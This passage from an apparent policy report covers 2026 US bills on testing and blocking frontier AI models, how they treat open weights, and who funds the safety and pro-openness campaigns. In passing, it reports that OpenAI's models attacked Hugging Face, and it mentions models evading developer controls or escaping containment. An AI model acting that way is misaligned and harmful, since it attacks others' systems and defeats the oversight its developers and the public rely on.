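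Investors had stakes on both sides. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management signed the letter, wrote that K3 might be bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for essentially every other company in the world. Paul Roetzer of the AI education company SmarterX pointed out that Baker invests in companies that cheap AI helps. Andreessen Horowitz had bought shares in OpenAI and backed many start-ups that use open models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic but signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign, so shareholdings do not reliably predict a company's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's main source of revenue is a better guide, though even that did not predict that OpenAI and Google would sign.

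Supporters of openness also wanted help from the government. The letter asks for more computing power for start-ups. Ball wrote that, while he was in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models and give them away. Stigler thought established firms would rather have barriers to entry than subsidies. Here, many start-ups and their investors wanted subsidies, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked for measures that would have burdened their rivals.

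Some supporters of openness had no obvious commercial motive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI had defended open models for years before K3. Both sides had what Yandle called Baptists, who act on principle, and bootleggers, who stand to profit, although the bootleggers who favoured openness wanted to prevent a rule.

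The side defending open models prevailed that summer. The Decoder reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had feared OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House, and coordinated a response through private messages and calls. After the outcry, the administration set aside the harshest options and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Times* that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and mostly about money and market power.

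## Bills that would require approval before a model's release

The compulsory testing that Amodei asked for in July would need a law, and members of Congress had proposed several by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most ambitious: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A narrower House bill from July would require developers to be able to switch their models off, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic had also been showing congressional offices its own draft, which leaked in October. None of the five was law in early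 December.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who decides | If a model fails | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New Commerce regulator, relying on outside verifiers | No approval, so no release | Hashim and colleagues give none |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators, then the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block release | Civil penalties, amount unannounced |
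| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The verifier reports weaknesses and recommends corrections | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| "Kill switch" bill | For a federal cybersecurity agency to define | Department of Homeland Security | Order to shut down or limit the model | Up to $2 million a day for having no switch, $20 million for defying an order |
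| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | A federal court, if Commerce asks it | The court can block the model in narrow circumstances | Press accounts give none |

### How the bills treat open weights

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was clearly written to account for open release. Under the bill, deploying a model includes letting others copy and modify it, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model is one of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification". In either case, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and assessed risks no later than the release. Another clause requires security only for "nonpublic model weights". The definitions and reporting rules neither exempt open models nor place special restrictions on them.

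A developer's other duties grow with its size, measured over three years:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish the report, and must tell Commerce about a serious incident within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must hire a verifier with a government licence, who reports to Commerce at least every six months.

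King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, would rather have the statute rely on licensed verifiers than set detailed technical standards, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes.

The verifier would assess whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An open developer could count research, competition and privacy among the benefits. Like California's SB 1047, the bill disregards dangerous information in a model's answers if it is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Amazon, for example, could therefore get no credit for showing that its next open model was no more dangerous than Kimi K3.

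Models already on Hugging Face would need no report unless their developers changed them substantially, although a larger company's risk plan would have to cover all its frontier models. The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it could cover Moonshot, but collecting a fine in Beijing would be difficult. Even a capable model would be exempt if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, wherever it came from, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it.

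The bill is less clear about people who adapt open models. Its operation count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open frontier model ends up with a frontier model too. The bill does not specify whether the start-up counts as having trained the model with all that computing power or only with the little it added. The second reading seems better, since the first would impose the reporting duty and its fines on hobbyists.

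Much less is known about how the two newer bills would treat open weights. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release, but do not discuss open, foreign or already published models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. He introduced the bill on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service.

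The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open models either. It promises emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. That authority would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Open models now trail closed ones by well under a year, so they would probably match today's best closed models before the testing began.

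A 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would explicitly count open-source release as deployment and prohibit it unless the developer complied with an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update.

The "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency such as a loss of control. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents it covered. The bill could be the harshest of all for open models or could hardly affect them, depending, as with the shutdown clause in SB 1047, on whether the shutdown had to reach copies outside the developer's control. If it did, a company could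 owe $600 million for failing for 30 days to carry out an order it had no way to obey.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, to block a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each laboratory and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

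Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

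Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the possible harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim thought the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, though he praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

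Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and defended it as a version of proposals it had been making since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the text. Cimino also said that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, remained concerned, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept.

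Amodei asked for considerably more in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. The power to block training could matter most for open models, because it would apply while the developer still had the only copy of the model.

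The October draft would make it hard to block any model. That would be convenient for Anthropic, which fits the accusation of capture, but it would also apply to open rivals' models.

### One open release under the strictest and mildest rules

A hypothetical American company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. The model is a few months behind the best closed one. It refuses to help design a pathogen, but after a day of fine-tuning it gives useful help.

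Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. It would require government evaluators to test the model before the company could use it, even internally. Competent evaluators would find the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The government has not written the standards, but the model would probably fail any serious one, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The company could retrain the model without the dangerous material, which would be expensive. It could also keep the weights private and sell monitored access, which might satisfy the evaluators, but the model would then be closed. The main difference under the MONITOR Act is that the company would have to wait for permission even if nobody objected.

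Suppose instead that the evaluators find nothing, the company publishes the model, and six months later someone discovers that it can do serious harm when connected to a new laboratory tool. The Secretary issues an emergency order. The company deletes its files and shuts down its service, and large hosts probably stop serving the model, whether or not the order binds them. But everyone who has already downloaded it can keep running it. Whatever the statute says about withdrawing approval, in practice the approval became final when the company published the model.

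Even if its model is approved, a company might have to pay for harm the model causes. If "unintended actions" include those of copies that strangers have altered, the company would face a liability with no clear end and no way to reduce it, and its lawyers might advise against publishing the model. An open release would be much safer for the company if the liability ends when someone else substantially modifies the model.

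Anthropic's draft would be the mildest test. Evaluators would visit periodically, so a developer might publish a model's weights between visits. If evaluators found a danger before release, they would tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to go to court. Proving an "imminent" risk would be difficult while the weights were still private, since no criminal would have them yet. Once the weights were public, the risk might well be imminent, but a court order would come too late. A judge could take a month over a closed model and still stop it, but the developer of an open model could publish the weights during that month unless the judge first issued a temporary order.

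### Whether equal testing is neutral

Supporters of these bills argue that testing open and closed models equally favours neither. They say a pathogen is just as deadly if the model that helped design it was open, and that exempting open models would let a company escape testing by publishing its weights, a step it cannot reverse. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants developers to test every frontier model before public release and add adequate safeguards to any with dangerous capabilities. It also wants evaluation to continue after release. ARI (2026) and other safety groups wrote to the Senate on 16 September asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but their letter does not mention open weights.

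After Amodei's July statement, Masnick (2026) took the opposing view in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, arguing that Anthropic rejected a ban in name while seeking to ban everything that made open models good. On this view, an equal test is a de facto ban because only a closed developer can correct a mistake. A closed model that fails can get a better filter and pass next week, whereas an open model has to be safe at the first attempt, even with its safeguards removed and after any later modification. ARI's continuing evaluation would help a closed provider decide what to repair, but an open developer would mostly learn of faults it could no longer fix.

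A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose testers have a 1% chance of missing an ability that would cause $100 million of damage a month. A closed provider fixes it after one month, while criminals use copies of an open model for two years:

Closed: 0.01 × $100 million × 1 month = $1 million of expected damage

Open: 0.01 × $100 million × 24 months = $24 million of expected damage

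To bring the open model down to the same expected damage, testers would have to cut their chance of a miss to about 0.04%. These numbers are invented, and defenders might adapt before the two years were up. But a regulator that set the same limit on expected harm for both models would need far stronger evidence from the open developer.

That is unequal treatment in effect, but it reflects a real difference in risk, so it doesn't make the test unfair. The opponents' argument is stronger against two ways of writing the rule. If a developer must show that it can correct or withdraw its model, every open model fails, however harmless. If the test doesn't account for what existing models can already do, it could block an American open model while an equally dangerous Chinese one remained free to download. A test that measures how much danger a release would add, and lets developers pass by removing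 dangerous knowledge from the training data, would still allow many open models.

### A safe harbour for open weights

The Manhattan Institute would use the law to get more open models released. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation of their models. In July, Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let laboratories share information about such threats, with guardrails against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Under the institute's proposal, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

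The schedule is meant to make American open releases predictable. They are currently voluntary and occasional, so businesses cannot plan around the next one, and many developers start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The safe harbour would require publication of a model that passed the test, whereas the MONITOR Act would only permit it. If the published versions were older models, their earlier use behind closed access might also reveal dangers that testers had missed.

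Deciding which models are safe to publish would still be difficult under the proposal, and a strict evaluator could leave the schedule empty. A laboratory that thought its weights were worth more than the antitrust protection could decline the offer. Still, the proposal is one of the few plans under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give up something valuable in return for help against Chinese rivals.

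A 2025 draft statute by Dean Ball deals instead with responsibility for modified copies. It treats open release as one of several ways to distribute a model, and makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version. This rule could limit the original company's exposure under the SAFE AI Act, though a victim might then have no one to sue who could pay damages.

### Prospects in the next Congress

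House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies appeal to a federal court. The negotiators had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

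The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main bills with a formal Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act but had not formally backed the revised one. Any bill not passed by January will have to be reintroduced.

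## Who pays for each side's campaigns

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections that produced the new Congress. Safety groups relied mostly on a few foundations until 2026, when Anthropic and undisclosed donors gave one safety group tens of millions of dollars. Hardly any of the donors on either side publicly set money aside for a campaign about open weights.

### The foundations behind the safety groups

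Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant database lists about $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety in late 2022 and about $4 million in 2023, both for general support, which the Center could spend as it liked. In June 2023, the Center proposed the thresholds that would have covered Llama 2. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay the people who wrote the proposal, but general support grants don't show that it requested the proposal or knew about it.

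Open Philanthropy also funded much of the early research on AI and biological weapons. 1a3orn was referring to it in 2023 when complaining that a single foundation had paid for most of the weak papers behind the case against open models. The complaint is fair, though a field's main funder will have paid for good papers as well as bad ones. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The following January, RAND published its controlled study, which found that language models gave people planning a biological attack no significant help, so the foundation's grantees did not always report alarming results.

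The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute digital coins that it valued at about $665 million. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. Buterin does not sell closed models and is a well-known supporter of open-source software, so his gift is hard to explain as an attempt to protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

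The Center for AI Policy, whose 2024 model bill included prison terms, was much poorer. In spring 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations. He argued in a series of essays that the big safety funders spent too much on research and too little on political advocacy. The group closed within the year. If wealthy backers had wanted prison terms for releasing open models, they could have kept the group open for a small fraction of what AI donors later spent on one congressional primary.

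### Politico's investigations and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to distant catastrophes, and that the resulting rules would favour the leading laboratories.

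Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied pushing its fellows towards any view of AI. The arrangement is not unusual, since scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions. A senator's office with no other technical staff will tend to rely on the one person who understands AI, and a programme financed by people worried about catastrophe will probably attract applicants who share the worry. Politico's reporting was good evidence of access, but showing that a fellow changed a bill would require drafts or testimony from inside the office.

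That December, a second Politico investigation reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year it received the $15 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND defended its independence and said it had given officials expert advice. Many safety advocates wanted the order's reporting rule for very large training runs, but its clause on open weights led only to NTIA advising the government to leave them unrestricted for now.

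### Ties between the funders and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023.

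There are also financial ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz invested in the same round and later moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Before it collapsed in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic and gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety.

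Some people who chose which safety groups to fund therefore stood to gain, personally or through their families, if Anthropic did well. That is a conflict of interest, and readers of those groups' studies should know about it. It does not prove that anyone made the grants to benefit Anthropic, and the dates make that unlikely as a general explanation. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's page on that grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother, who then worked at OpenAI.

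Moskovitz's fortune also complicates the accusation, because it comes mainly from shares in Facebook, now Meta, which was the leading publisher of open weights when his foundation funded the Center for AI Safety. The groups he funded did not always agree with Anthropic, either. The Center's political arm sponsored the strict early version of SB 1047, which Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken.

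Future donations may create a stronger tie. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the company's growth has made very large. A safety group that hopes for some of that money has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

### Who gains from cheap open models

At July 2026 prices, a company generating 100 million output tokens a day could cut its daily bill from $5,000 to $1,500 by switching from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Moonshot's K3. Because K3's weights are public, the company could pay that $1,500 to an American host instead of Moonshot.

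The company might also respond to the lower price by using more tokens. Its original $5,000 would buy 333 million tokens a day from K3, more than three times as many as before, and processing them would require chips. The money would go to the host and its suppliers, such as Nvidia, and none of it to Anthropic.

Application companies gain at first, but they may not keep the savings. Any rival can download the same model, so competition should push prices down until much of the benefit reaches users. Closed laboratories lose some customers and may have to cut prices for the rest. If Anthropic had matched K3's price, its revenue per output token would have fallen by 70%.

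Nvidia could also lose money because of open models, which squeeze the profit margins that closed laboratories partly rely on to buy its chips. Axios points out that restricting open models could hurt even the closed laboratories by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. That harm is probably smaller than the benefit of losing a cheap competitor.

Most individual users gain too little from open models to hire a lobbyist. People who might be harmed by a future AI-assisted attack don't hire one either, because they don't know that they would be the victims. Companies with a commercial interest have therefore paid for much of the campaign for openness, while foundations paid for most of the early campaign for safety rules.

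### Lobbying in Washington

Companies' quarterly lobbying reports give one total for all subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how much was spent on open weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than double its spending a year earlier. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million.

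Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter in defence of open models, thus spent more than twice as much as the two companies accused of lobbying against such models. Meta also lobbies on matters such as privacy and children's use of social media, so the totals don't show that twice as much was spent on lobbying for open models. Google and Microsoft also spent about $6.5 million and $5 million respectively over the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

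Spending rose again in the third quarter. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures add up to $4.42 million, so the two counts must use different methods and should not be combined into one series. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

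Companies also lobby through trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending in the first quarter by 11 technology and AI companies and their associations combined.

### The election committees

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated AI spending in the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It has raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). It gave $20 million each to a committee that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

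Andreessen and Horowitz had already explained in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that they were entering politics because they saw bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups. But Leading the Future is not simply a campaign for start-ups or open models, because Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells closed models, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested both in OpenAI and in many companies that use open ones. These donors disagree about how much competition OpenAI should face, but they can all agree on fewer rules. OpenAI says little about its own part in the network. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told *Wired* that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

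The rival network belongs to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. It said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. The group's tax status lets it keep its donors' names secret, so the public does not know who gave most of the rest. Together, the undisclosed donors gave more than Anthropic did.

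Anthropic (2026) says that nobody may use the $40 million it gave Public First Action to influence the election of any candidate. Public First Action can comply and still benefit at election time, because Anthropic's money could pay for policy work and public education and leave other donors' money for its super PACs. It had raised at least $60 million from other donors by June, more than enough to cover the $24.3 million that Koltai's figures show it passed to its three super PACs. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

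In its announcement of the July gift, Anthropic asks for a way to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and for measures against distillation. The announcement does not mention open weights, but either policy could affect open models, depending on how Congress wrote the law. Leading the Future wants to override state laws. That could also affect open models, because it would protect their developers from a state that copied the early drafts of SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the purpose of Leading the Future's spending as blocking such state rules and punishing the lawmakers who propose them.

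The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First's committees spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two sides. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an opponent of regulation.

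After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Many of their advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai describes one from Leading the Future's network that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". How people voted after seeing those advertisements is therefore not evidence of their views on model weights. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

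Meta put $65 million into its own political committees for the midterms and took back $25 million in October, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

None of the totals below includes a separate published amount for open weights.

| Payer and recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | The institute's work in general |
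| Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety | 2022 and 2023 | About $9.2 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy for Horizon's first fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Technical staff for government |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | 2023 | More than $15 million | AI and biosecurity |
| Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders to Leading the Future | August 2025 to November 2026 | $125 million | Light rules that override state laws |
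| All donors to Public First Action | By June 2026 | More than $80 million | AI safeguards |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | February and July 2026 | $40 million, half of it included in the row above | Public education and policy |
| Meta to its own committees | By October 2026 | $40 million after the refund | Elections |
| Federal lobbying by Meta | April to September 2026 | About $11.9 million | Many subjects |
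| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | Many subjects |

Adding up such figures can count the same money more than once. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of technology money in the 2026 elections, that donations, committee funds and election spending are the same money at three stages. Her headline total of $526.6 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry. For AI alone, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from developers and key individuals to the industry's super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That sum includes gifts from both Anthropic and its opponents, so it measures the industry's political presence rather than either side's strength.

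With Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action had raised at least $100 million by October, not far short of Leading the Future. That month, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was no longer true.

### Access, selection and motive

Funding records can show who had the money to promote their views and whom they paid, but they seldom show why. The same is true of funding for open-model advocacy, where companies have paid for advocates and research much as Open Philanthropy did on the other side.

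IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which opposed New York's bill, in December 2023. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. According to Axios, the group wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Meta also commissioned a 2025 study of the economic benefits of open AI from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The study may be right, but its topic suited Meta's side of the dispute.

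Andreessen Horowitz has gained the kind of access to government that worried Politico in Horizon's case. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile account, Johnston (2026) notes that former partners of the firm took important government jobs. One was Sriram Krishnan, who was among the White House officials who opposed the 2025 measures against Chinese models. That position would have benefited his old firm's investments, but he may well have held it sincerely, just as a Horizon fellow may sincerely fear a pandemic.

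The firm is also one of the few donors to have earmarked money for open models, though that money paid for software, not political campaigns. In August 2023 it began giving grants to individual developers of open-source AI tools, without taking shares in return.

Donors and the groups they fund can also disagree about a particular bill, so a group's donor list does not always predict its position. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill that requires outside audits of the largest AI developers. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it. Transformer reports that Leading the Future's non-profit arm, which depends on money from both OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, supported the bill only after it had passed.

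EleutherAI's funding would have been just as misleading a guide to its position on SB 1047. Open Philanthropy gave the research group a grant in 2023 to study how models work internally, and the following summer EleutherAI joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in criticising the bill. Open Philanthropy also funded the parent organisation of the bill's sponsor.
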